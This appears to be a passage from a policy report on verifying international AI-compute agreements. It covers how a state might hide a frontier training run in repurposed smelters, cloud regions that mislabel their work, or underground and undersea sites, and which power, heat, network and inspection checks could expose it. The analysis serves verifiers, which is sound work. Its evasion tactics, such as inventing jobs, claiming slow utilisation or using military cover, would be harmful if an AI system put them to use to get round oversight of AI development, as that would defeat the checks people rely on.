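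The operator could instead lower the current in all five lines by about 10%, which would free roughly 50 MW without leaving one roof cold in a thermal image. The rectifier meters would detect that too.

An operator who diverted a whole line's power would probably do so for months or years. The cells freeze within hours of losing power, so the operator can't take a line's electricity for just the three days that 75,000 H100s would need for 10^25 FLOP. Restarting a line is also expensive. Alcoa has kept the fourth line at its Warrick smelter in Indiana idle since 2016, and MarketBeat reports that restarting it would cost about $100 million. The shortfall in metal output would therefore grow, but the annual production figures might reach the verifier long after the training run had finished.

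Warrick also shows that a line can stand idle for a decade for ordinary reasons. Subtracting Massena's capacity from Alcoa's US output leaves about 170,000 tonnes for Warrick. If three lines produce it, each uses about 90 MW. Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, listed power availability among the obstacles to restarting the fourth line, so the plant apparently does not have another 90 MW or so to spare. An idle line is suspicious only if the site's power use did not fall when the line shut down.

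### Smelters that became mines and data centers

Former smelters attract computing companies because of their electrical connections. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites an estimate that a new American smelter needs power at about $40 per megawatt-hour for decades to compete. A data center can operate normally at about $115. At that price, the electricity for one tonne of aluminium would cost $1,610 instead of $560. A state that announced a new smelter where power is expensive would have to explain who was paying the difference.

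Alcoa's other Massena plant, Massena East, closed in 2014. Bitcoin miners moved into part of it about four years later, and according to Global Energy Monitor's *Massena Complex*, it was the largest data center in the United States in 2018. Its substation can supply up to 435 MW. The miners needed little besides power and shelter, and most of the old smelting equipment is still in the building, covered in dust. A satellite image of the halls alone might not have shown that the site had changed hands, but its shipments of alumina and metal had stopped.

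The next stage would be far more visible. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) describes plans for a data center of 1.5 million square feet and 635 MW, about 70% of the output of the nearby dam. 凤凰网 reports that the developer, the bitcoin company NYDIG, has applied for another 200 MW to supply it. Residents packed a town meeting to object, and a group from the Mohawk community of Akwesasne has led the opposition. The town board voted 3–2 against a local moratorium, but a statewide one had already frozen the project, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). A government that controlled its press and planning system could avoid such a dispute but would still have to put up the buildings.

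The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, is being converted directly into an AI data center. WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026) reports that Century Aluminum closed it in 2022 because of high energy prices, and that talks about restarting it failed. The buyer, TeraWulf, got about 480 MW of existing power, several high-voltage lines and a live substation, according to tED magazine's *TeraWulf Acquires Brownfield Sites in Kentucky and Maryland*. The site also has more than 250 acres of buildable land.

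TeraWulf has leased the site to Anthropic for 20 years (TeraWulf, 2026). It plans to build a new 401 MW (IT power) campus there rather than move servers into the potrooms. The campus should begin operating in the second half of 2027 and reach full size by early 2028. Even with the power connection in place, the first computers should start about a year and a half after TeraWulf announced the purchase in February 2026.

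A state could try to fit AI servers into the old halls instead. Potrooms are long, tall sheds designed to let hot air rise, so they would need new floors, new power distribution and, like the old factory that houses Colossus, new cooling equipment outside. The substation and transmission lines would look the same, and the roofs might too, but the coolers and the missing freight would give the site away.

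The workforce would also notice the change. TeraWulf says in its energy plan for Hawesville that the smelter's closure eliminated more than 600 local jobs and has so far cost the power company, Big Rivers, about $40 million in transmission revenue. A state that kept drawing the power could spare its utility that loss, but several hundred smelter workers would still know that the plant had stopped making metal. The state would have to pay them to keep quiet or find them other work.

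Verifiers can list closed industrial sites in advance. The United States had about 30 primary smelters in 1980, and Aluminum Market Update names ten former industrial sites that Alcoa alone is trying to sell, including former smelters in Washington State, Tennessee and North Carolina. Some closed plants no longer have a usable power connection, and others have openly been converted to other uses. Alcoa sold its Eastalco site to the developer Quantum Loophole, whose plans for a group of data centers included making them less visible from public roads. Since developers can have innocent reasons for keeping a data center out of sight, verifiers would do better to check which closed smelters are drawing power again.

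## Presenting the site as an ordinary cloud region

AI servers would immediately disprove a claim that a site is a smelter or bitcoin mine, but they are consistent with a cloud region because cloud companies buy AI chips to rent out. The state would be telling the truth about the building, the substation, the cooling equipment and the chip orders. It would be lying only about what some of the chips are computing, which satellite images can't show.

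### Who is using the chips

Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we sometimes still don't know who uses it, and what portion they use". AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, whichever AI company uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tries to identify the users, but gives wide ranges for the AI labs of Google and Meta. Neither company is trying to deceive a treaty verifier, but outsiders still can't tell how they divide their chips between the labs, cloud customers and other products.

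Huawei's campus at Horinger has the same ambiguity. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), a Chinese state press report, announced it as a 398-hectare Huawei Cloud project. Cottier and Bye think it probably serves many kinds of users, although its servers are designed mainly for training and running large AI models. China Daily also lists China Mobile, China Telecom and the national weather service among the organisations with projects in the surrounding development zone.

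Huawei openly acknowledges having AI chips at Horinger, and no agreement limits how it uses them. If an agreement did, a verifier with only satellite images could not tell whether the chips were training a new model, running a chatbot for a bank's customers or forecasting the weather.

### What remains visible from outside

A state could claim that its halls hold mostly conventional servers, which run websites, databases and office software. Or it could admit that they are full of AI chips but claim that the chips only do inference. The table grades how strongly each sign visible from outside would count against each claim if the site were really a training cluster.

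| Sign | At a training cluster | Against a claim of conventional servers | Against a claim of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI chips among the servers | Nearly all servers have them | Strong, but needs purchase records or access | None |
| Power per rack | 50 kW or more at newer sites | Strong | None |
| Liquid cooling | Common at newer sites | Fairly strong | None |
| Traffic to the outside | Very little | Moderate | Weak |
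| Location near users | Unnecessary | Weak | Almost none |
| Number of customers | One or a few | Moderate | Weak |
| Commercial records | No genuine customers for some of the chips | Moderate | Moderate |

The grades in the last column are poor because inference now uses halls as large as those used for training. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and does not currently plan to train models on them. Epoch AI expects a future Horinger building with about 76,000 chips of this kind to add 135 MW and 37,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratios, DeepSeek's chips would need about 280 MW and equal roughly 78,000 H100s, nearly as many as the Horinger campus has now.

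Training sites and ordinary cloud regions often use identical machines too. According to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), Huawei sells its newest large system for both training and inference, on models of up to 10 trillion parameters.

A high share of AI chips is no longer unusual either. According to China Daily, the group of data center parks that includes Hohhot and Ulanqab had 291,000 petaflops of computing capacity in May 2026, of which 273,000, or 94%, was AI computing. (A petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second.) Most of the servers could still be conventional, though, because AI chips are so much faster than ordinary processors.

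Power per rack and liquid cooling can distinguish AI halls from conventional ones, but not training from inference. A rack of conventional servers typically draws 5 to 10 kW. Huawei publishes standard designs for AI data centers with 50, 70 and 132 kW per rack, and Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* advertises fully liquid-cooled sites in three Chinese provinces that can remove 80 kW of heat from each rack. Huawei Cloud rents these sites to businesses for any AI work, so dense racks there would be as consistent with an ordinary cloud region as with a disguised training site.

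Traffic used to be a better clue. A conventional region sends out video, files and web pages all day, while a training cluster needs only a modest outside connection. Text from an AI model, however, takes up very little space. If 75,000 H100s each produced 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the whole site would send out:

75,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 2.4 Gbit/s

Packaging the text for delivery would multiply the amount of data several times, but a single pair of optical fibres can carry thousands of times as much. Low traffic would therefore be inconsistent with a claim that the site streams video, but not with a claim that it runs a chatbot.

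Cloud companies traditionally build near large cities to keep delays short, but Chinese policy now steers data centers away from them. Inner Mongolia is one of eight national computing hubs under the "East Data, West Computing" plan, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026). A signal takes about 14 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Hohhot to Shanghai and back, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. A remote site is still a little odd for services that need very quick replies, such as online games.

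The number of customers has become a poor guide to whether a site is used for training. A single customer doesn't imply training, because one company can use 160,000 chips for inference alone, as DeepSeek plans to do. A site with several customers may still be a frontier training site, as with Colossus 2.

Commercial records have lost the least value, because training a secret model brings in no money from users. But most public records show who is building a site rather than what runs there. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, lists its sources in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, including state permits for diesel generators, investor presentations and local news. One Texas permit file held 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate site under the name Longhorn Data Center. Cleanview also found developers using holding companies to hide their identities for as long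 as possible.

Contracts, invoices and bank payments would be more useful, because a region that supposedly rents out 20,000 chips should have customers who paid to use them. A state could order its own companies to pose as customers, or pay itself through them. Foreign customers are harder to invent, and the verifier could ask them how many chip-hours they bought.

The daily cycle in electricity use still distinguishes inference from training fairly well, so a flat load at a supposed inference site needs an explanation. A believable one is that the site saves jobs that can wait and runs them at night.

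### What the operator would declare

Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their large clusters and what each is used for. For a training job, the declaration would include the model, data, code and some intermediate results. The verifier then has to check that the operator ran each declared job, that the job obeyed the rules, and that no large job is missing. A hidden training run inside a cloud region can fail any of these checks, depending on whether the operator mislabels it or leaves it out.

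A verifier can use compute accounting to check for jobs the operator hasn't reported. The verifier works out how much computing the chips could have done, subtracts the reported work and asks about the rest. Unlike a search for evidence of training, this requires the operator to show what the chips were doing.

### A region with 20,000 chips

Suppose a declared cloud region has 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers and draws about 20 MW. The operator reports the work of 16,000 of the GPUs over 30 days and secretly trains a model on the other 4,000.

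Inspectors start by counting the chips and installing cameras, as they would at any declared site. If the operator had declared only 16,000 chips, the count would find the other 500 servers, provided that the inspectors could enter every hall. With all the chips counted, the time available is:

20,000 chips × 720 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours

An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour (989 trillion a second × 3,600), so the region's maximum for the month is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Real programs achieve only part of peak speed. Baker and colleagues put this share, called utilisation, anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, with about 50% common in training.

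Assume that all the declared work is legal training, running at 50%. The operator reports 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier converts this back into chip time:

chip-hours explained = reported FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × achievable utilisation)

= 2.05 × 10^25 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 11.5 million

That leaves 2.9 million chip-hours, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for the whole month. At half speed, those chips could have performed 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

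The operator might say that the 4,000 chips were idle. Power readings would test that, because an idle H100 draws about 667 W less from the grid than a busy one, so 4,000 idle chips would lower the site's load by 2.7 MW, or 13%. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. Those readings leave out most of the power used by cooling and other equipment, which the verifier would otherwise have to estimate and subtract.

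The operator could also claim that the declared work ran slowly, which is harder to refute. If all 20,000 chips had run at 40% utilisation instead of 50%, the same 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP would have filled the whole month. The verifier therefore needs to know what utilisation a competent operator could achieve with that program on those chips. It could run part of the program on its own H100s and measure the speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could avoid falsely accusing honest but inefficient operators by helping them reach the expected speed, possibly with compensation.

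Inference makes this excuse much more believable. A chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so utilisation can be 10% or less, and it varies with the number of users and the length of their requests. If the declared work were inference at 10% utilisation, spreading it over the extra 4,000 chips would lower utilisation to 8%, and few verifiers could say with confidence that this was too low.

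The verifier can also make a separate estimate of the work by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number depends on the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. Even in a well-run cluster, temperature matters enough that Meta saw its training speed for Llama 3 vary by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think small errors may be achievable for a known type of work, but they list the modelling as an unsolved research problem.

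### Checking the reported jobs

The operator could account for the missing 4,000 chips by inventing jobs, so the verifier also has to check that the reported work took place. For training, it can start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of the run with the declared data and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, it can repeat some of the requests.

If a fifth of the reported chip-hours were fictitious and the verifier repeated 20 randomly chosen pieces of work, it would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of missing every fictitious piece. If each piece took eight chips one hour, the check would use 160 of the 14.4 million chip-hours.

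The calculation assumes that every invented job fails when the verifier repeats it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate results that pass a partial repeat, and that further tests are needed to expose them. An operator could also report the same work twice. Exact comparison is difficult even when the operator is honest, because tiny rounding differences can change a model's text. The operator would also have to keep customers' requests long enough for the verifier to select some.

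Network sensors would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's files. Baker and colleagues describe devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, so the verifier can compare it with the traffic the declared job should produce. A training run in which the chips exchange updates would look out of place in a hall that the operator says is only answering users' requests.

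In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the network rather than monitor it. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to everything else would be too slow for training, though fast enough for text. Inspectors would need physical access but not the operator's code.

Low-communication training has made the limit harder to set. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 128 chips produce about 4 Mbit/s of text, while the two-site training example in the network section needed 180 Mbit/s per site. A limit of about 10 Mbit/s would allow ordinary chat, but it would block customers who work with video or large files. A state could also stay under it by synchronising its groups less often, which would make training somewhat less efficient.

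The verifier could also classify the work without inspecting the program. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work on Nvidia chips with 98.2% accuracy, using readings such as power, temperature and memory use. These readings do not reveal the model or its data, but the method depends on the operator being unable to alter them.

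Some customers use AI chips for non-AI work, such as weather simulation or film rendering. A verifier can't check this work by repeating a training step. Baker and colleagues suggest that the customer could move the job to ordinary processors, which the accounts don't cover, or that the verifier could examine the code. A weather service might not mind showing its program openly.

Staff can reveal some of what instruments miss. The people who assign chips to customers would know if 500 servers were not rented to any listed customer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement should require operators to send employees regularly to an office controlled by the verifier, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer.

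Compute accounting never explains every chip-hour. If the verifier could explain only 90% of the chip-hours in this region, 2,000 chips might still be training in secret. They would take 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and nearly four months to perform 10^25. For a region of this size, that margin is too wide under a treaty with a low compute limit, but it would probably be acceptable under a rule about the largest models, as long as the operator could not combine the unexplained shares of many regions.

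### Confidential customers

Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' data private, and an AI company would not want a foreign government to copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. An operator hiding a training site could therefore refuse to open its records for the same reasons an honest operator might.

The verifier needs less information than this objection would require. For most customers, the number of chips and hours is enough, since a business that rents 50 chips for a month uses only 0.25% of the region's chip-hours. But the customers exempt from further checks must together use a small share of the region. If the operator attributed a fifth of it to them, the verifier would again have 4,000 unexplained chips and would need to check a random sample of those customers.

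For large jobs, Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster, a small group of computers on which the verifier repeats the work. The verifier supplies and guards the computers. The operator guards the room and controls everything that leaves it, so the verifier could take away a result such as "pass" or "fail" but not the model. Each side has to trust its own guards but not the other side's equipment.

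Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It would be more convenient than a guarded room, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind.

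### Regions that foreign companies run

The company that runs a cloud region may be based in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles a registry of 775 built or planned data center projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
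|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The registry relies on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues say that the Chinese figures are probably too low because projects in China are poorly documented. The largest group by number has no known operator, which makes it hard for a verifier to start with the operator's records.

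International law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could require an American operator to keep records of large training jobs in the Gulf or in Europe. China could do the same with Chinese operators in Africa and South Asia. These records would give a verifier information that the host country does not fully control. If the host and the operator's home country each had to declare the cloud region, the verifier could compare the two declarations.

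A Chinese verifier would worry that an American company running a cloud region in a third country could train a forbidden model there at its own government's request, and that both declarations would be false. A foreign operator is reassuring only if its own government is not involved in the violation. An agreement would therefore need inspectors from the rival power, or from outside both countries, at the largest of these regions.

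A state could also rent chips abroad under a company's name instead of building a disguised site. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies report large or suspicious customers, since they can notice a violation sooner than an international verifier. If a cloud company failed to report a tenant that had occupied thousands of chips for months, that would suggest the cloud company was involved.

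### Sovereignty

Governments that build data centers at home to escape foreign control may see meters and inspectors as another form of that control. Richardson and colleagues' figures weaken this objection where an American or Chinese company already runs the region, because a foreign government has some legal power over the site with or without a treaty. The objection is stronger for regions that a state owns and runs itself.

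Nuclear inspections provide a partial answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends inspectors who read their instruments on site while the host's staff watch. Baker and colleagues would apply the same rules to meters in data centers and let the host take apart a random sample of the meters to check for spying equipment. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the address of a cloud region.

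The comparison with IAEA inspections is weaker inside the building. An inspector measures material that is much the same in every country, whereas a cloud region handles the private business of thousands of companies, some of them foreign. A host government could quite easily accept power meters and chip counts but still refuse to let anyone rerun the cloud customers' workloads. The verifier would then know how many chips the region had and how hard they were running, but would have to rely on sensors and staff to learn what the chips were computing.

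## Putting the site underground or under water

Inspectors checking a cloud region start with a building they can find and enter. A state could instead put the cluster inside a mountain or on the seabed, where satellites can't photograph the computing halls. The site would still use as much electricity and give off as much heat as one on the surface, and building it would leave other traces.

| Sign | Under rock | Under the sea |
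|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | Out of sight | Out of sight |
| Cooling yard | Absent only if a river, lake or sea takes the heat | Absent |
| Heat in thermal images | A warm patch where the water comes out | Usually too dilute to detect |
| Power supply | High-voltage line and substation near the entrance | Platform, subsea cables and a landing point on shore |
| Construction | Excavated rock, entrances, ventilation shafts, lorries | Crane ships and cable-laying ships |

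### Getting 100 MW out of a mountain

Air is a poor way to cool a buried site. A 100 MW site needs 5,600 cubic metres of air a second, but a two-lane road tunnel carries only about 500 at a wind speed of 10 metres a second. The site would need about eleven such tunnels for the exhaust and eleven more for the intake.

Water takes up much less room. If it warms by 10 °C, the flow is:

100,000 kW ÷ (4,180 kJ per m³ per °C × 10 °C) = 2.4 m³ per second

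A pipe 1.2 metres across could carry that flow, although it is about as much water as the households in a city of a million people use. Without a large body of water nearby, the operator would need cooling towers or dry coolers on the surface that would look the same as those at any other data center.

The surrounding rock could take the heat only briefly, because heat spreads through rock very slowly. Suppose the halls have 60,000 square metres of floor, wall and ceiling, the rock starts at 10 °C, and the air inside holds its surface at 40 °C. For typical granite, the heat flowing into each square metre after t seconds is:

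2.6 × 30 ÷ √(3.14 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × t) watts

The rock could absorb all 100 MW for about ten minutes. After a day it could absorb 8 MW, and after a month 1.5 MW. Drilling into the rock would help, but storing 100 days of heat would mean warming 13 million cubic metres of rock by 30 °C, which would require hundreds of kilometres of boreholes.

A short training run is harder to rule out. A 100 MW cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and an underground reservoir of about 210,000 cubic metres of cold water could absorb the heat from the run by warming 30 °C. The reservoir would be about as large as the halls, so the state would have to dig out twice as much rock, and it would still have to get rid of the heat afterwards.

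Heat takes centuries to diffuse through 100 metres of rock, so a thermal image of the mountain above the site would look normal while the cluster ran. A verifier would have to look for the cooling water instead.

### Warm water in rivers, lakes and the sea

The strongest evidence that a river can hide a buried site comes from Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, where the Soviet Union ran three underground reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Zhang and von Hippel put their combined heat at up to 6,000 MW, sixty times the heat from the site considered here. The reactors discharged it into the Yenisei, which carries at least several thousand cubic metres of water a second. If the heat had mixed perfectly with the river water, the best civilian thermal satellite of 2000 might not have detected even this much.

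Mixing is rarely perfect, and warm water from a simple outfall tends to follow one bank before it spreads. An operator could improve the mixing by discharging through a long pipe with many holes in deep water, which Zhang and von Hippel describe as a theoretical way to conceal a discharge. A smaller river, carrying 50 cubic metres a second, would end up about 0.5 °C warmer, but it might be only 40 metres wide. That is less than half a Landsat thermal pixel, so the satellite would average the water with its banks. An image with 3.5-metre pixels should show the warm streak near the outfall.

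Lakes hide heat less well. A lake loses roughly 30 watts per square metre to the air and sky for each degree it warms, so 100 MW of heat would warm a one-square-kilometre lake by about 3 °C. In a cold winter, ordinary satellite images might show open water on it while neighbouring lakes were frozen.

The sea is the best place to get rid of heat. If a tidal current of 0.5 metres per second mixed 100 MW of waste heat through a strip of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, the water would warm by only 0.05 °C. No thermal satellite could distinguish that from natural variation.

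### How much rock a 100 MW site displaces

A 100 MW site has about 9,400 servers with eight H100s each, which fill 2,350 racks at four servers to a rack. If each rack needs 3 square metres including its share of the aisles, and the power and cooling rooms take up twice as much space as the racks, the floor area is 21,000 square metres. With ceilings 8 metres high, the volume is about 170,000 cubic metres, and a kilometre of access tunnel adds 50,000, for a total of 220,000. The newest racks, which hold more computing power each, might reduce that total by only a sixth, because the power and cooling rooms would stay the same size.

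Excavating the data center would be a big job but not an unusual one. The rock would weigh about 590,000 tonnes, close to the 630,000 tonnes that the United States removed from Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado for a Cold War command center. The Lærdal road tunnel in Norway produced about 2.5 million cubic metres, eleven times as much as the data center would. Removing the data center's rock in 25-tonne loads would take 24,000 lorry trips, or 65 a day for a year. Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock, so a heap 10 metres deep would cover about 3.5 hectares.

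A state can avoid nearly all the digging by using an existing mine. On Norway's west coast, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies an old olivine mine with about 120,000 square metres of potential floor space, cooled by cold fjord water. Its owners have advertised room for more than 200 MW. Near Stavanger, Green Mountain runs a data center in a former NATO ammunition store and cools it with water from 100 metres down in the fjord. Both companies advertise their sites, so they are evidence that the engineering works, but not that anyone could keep such a site secret. The location of an old mine is known, however, so a verifier could list the large ones near deep water and watch for new power lines.

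Where there is no suitable mine, the state needs a reason to dig, and an underground hydropower station would be a good one. It would explain the cavern, the excavated rock, the water flowing out and the high-voltage lines. But the cover story fails because a data center draws electricity from the lines instead of supplying it. A state might put a cluster inside a real station and use some of its output on site. The verifier could then compare the power reaching the grid with what the station should have generated, given the water's flow and the height it falls.

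### The data center off Shanghai

The best-known undersea data center is about 10 kilometres off the coast of Shanghai's Lingang area. Reports often give its capacity as 24 MW, including the local government's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (Lin-gang Special Area, 2026), but that is the planned total for two phases. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reported in February that the 2.3 MW first phase was running. The site entered full commercial operation in May, but *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (China Daily, 2026) still described 24 MW as the planned capacity in June. At 2.3 MW, the site could power about 2,000 H100s.

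Much of the site is visible even though the computers are under water. According to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026), the servers sit in a submerged cabin weighing 1,950 tons, while a platform above the water holds the power equipment. The site can draw on an offshore wind farm, the grid on land and a backup supply. Zhang also lists an onshore control center and two 35-kilovolt subsea cables. offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts ‘World’s First’ Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) puts the depth at only 10 metres.

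If every cabin held 2.3 MW, a 100 MW site would need 44 of them, and a heavy crane ship would have to lower each one. Ship crews would know about the work, and satellites would record the ships. HiCloud, one of the companies behind the project, still hopes to reach 500 MW, according to Fierce Network's *China's HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center*. *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft kept 855 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years and found that they failed less often than similar machines on land. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had closed its project. Industry experts considered the idea workable but hard to scale economically.

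An undersea data center would make a poor disguise for a frontier cluster today, because there are so few that each one attracts press coverage. Press coverage would be a weaker safeguard if they became common. The Shanghai site already has AI servers that support work on large language models, so a state could describe a larger site as an ordinary cloud region and lie only about what it computes. Counting the chips would be unusually hard, because inspectors can't walk through a sealed cabin on the seabed. An agreement could require the state to let them count the chips before the crew seals each cabin.

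### Detecting the digging

Spoil, the rock dug out of a tunnel, is the easiest sign of tunnelling to find. Fresh rock usually differs in colour from weathered ground, and the heap grows from one satellite image to the next. A state can spread the rock under a new road or crush it for concrete, but lorries still have to carry it there.

Under good conditions, some radar satellites can detect ground movement of a few millimetres by comparing images taken from nearly the same position on different dates. Tunnelling in soft ground might make the surface sink by a volume equal to 0.5% of the excavation. For a 220,000 cubic metre site, that is 1,100 cubic metres, or about 5 millimetres averaged over 20 hectares. In hard rock, which states prefer for large caverns, the movement could be ten times smaller, and radar would probably miss it.

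Seismometers can record the blasting. Crews might remove 200 cubic metres of rock with each blast, so the excavation would take about 1,100 blasts, or three a day for a year. Instruments within a few tens of kilometres should detect them, although a quarry would produce similar signals. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests can't replace these instruments, because it was designed to detect explosions equal to about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 3,000 times the size of a typical tunnel blast. Using a boring machine would avoid blasting.

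Gravity surveys can be used to search for an underground site because removing rock slightly weakens gravity above it. Directly above a 100 MW site 100 metres down, gravity would be weaker by roughly one part in five million. A good instrument on the ground can measure that, but instruments on aircraft would probably miss it, and the effect is far too small to detect from orbit. At 300 metres the signal would be about a fifth as strong and easy to confuse with natural differences in the rock. The survey team would also have to work on top of the site, which only the state could allow.

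Official assessments of these methods are not encouraging. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security concluded in 2012 that the border agency had no technology that could routinely and accurately find smuggling tunnels. A data hall is far larger and should be easier to find, but the agency could put sensors directly above the tunnels on its own side of the border. Searchers would also have many other buried sites to sort through. The US Defense Department told Congress in 2001 that there might be more than 10,000 hardened or deeply buried targets worldwide.

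Intelligence agencies have been better at finding underground sites than these instruments alone would suggest. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, before it began operating, and US officials said they had followed its construction for years. Its centrifuges needed only a tiny fraction of 100 MW, so its power use and heat would have been little help in finding it.

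In 1998, analysts wrongly suspected that a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea would house a nuclear reactor. After months of negotiation, American inspectors entered the site in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The analysts had correctly identified the digging, but could not determine its purpose without a visit.

### A closed base as the explanation

A military base doesn't need a detailed cover story, because it has no product for outsiders to check. Guards, fences, digging and a refusal to answer questions are all normal there. The state can even admit that the site has computers. The US National Security Agency's data center in Utah has a reported capacity of about 65 MW, and nobody expects the agency to disclose what programs it runs.

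A cover story that explains everything seen at a site must also fit the site's scale. The six backup generators at Cheyenne Mountain can supply about 10 MW in total, which suggests how much power a command bunker needs. A site drawing 100 MW would need a different explanation, and a classified data center is one of the few available. An agreement on AI training would therefore have to say whether its rules apply to military and intelligence computing, since a state would have no need to disguise an exempt site.

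Secrecy around a military complex near Beijing has encouraged speculation that it could house AI computing. The *Financial Times* reported on the complex on 30 January 2025, drawing on US officials and satellite images of a site of about 1,500 acres southwest of the city, according to Straight Arrow News's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Taiwan News reports that construction probably began in mid-2024 and that US intelligence officials believe holes at the site will hold bunkers for China's leaders. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" but wanted more data. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that signs banned drones and photography and that guards refused to discuss the project. A former US intelligence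 official thought the complex would replace a Cold War command center in the Western Hills.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later argued in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Webster was giving a personal opinion, based on the site's plenty of land, its reason for tight security, and a lake that could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Webster acknowledged that a preliminary, non-specialist search had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

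None of these reasons is evidence that AI servers are present. Many military bases have land and guards, and a modest lake would grow noticeably warmer if it cooled a frontier cluster. Webster adds that China would try to conceal any evidence, which is true but applies equally to any closed site in the country. A verifier would look for a power supply of hundreds of megawatts, a large water intake and chips missing from the national count. Until somebody finds one of these, the AI data center near Beijing remains speculation.

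### Access to closed sites

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. Access to military sites is especially hard to get. In 2012, IAEA inspectors asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, but the agency's director general did not enter it until September 2015. By then Iran had carried out extensive work there, which the agency said had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

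Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it must let them inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. While they wait, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site. Under the convention's managed access rules, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must then try to resolve the suspicion some other way. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these terms would work at a base that a government was determined to protect.

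Managed access works better for finding a training cluster than for finding chemicals, because the inspectors need not enter a command room or read a screen. They could follow the power cables and cooling pipes and measure how much electricity each part of the site uses. A bunker that used 5 MW, including any power it generated itself, could not hold a 100 MW cluster, and the host would have revealed little else. If one group of halls used 90 MW, the inspectors would ask to see a random sample of its racks, with any military displays covered.

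The 108 hours would give a cheating state time to remove the 9,400 servers if nobody were watching the exits. They weigh about 1,200 tonnes, which fewer than a hundred lorries could carry. The transformers, pipes and empty racks would be much harder to remove in time, and a bunker with 100 MW of cooling but no servers would be difficult to explain.

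## How small a cluster must be before a cover story is plausible

Moving the servers out of a 100 MW bunker would take close to a hundred lorries. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has only 125 servers, which one lorry could carry, and its power lines, cooling yard and workforce would be smaller too. Below some size, a state hardly needs a cover story because the site looks like thousands of others. That helps the state only if it can still break the agreement with so small a cluster, which depends on how long the cluster would take to train a forbidden model.

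### What fades as the site shrinks

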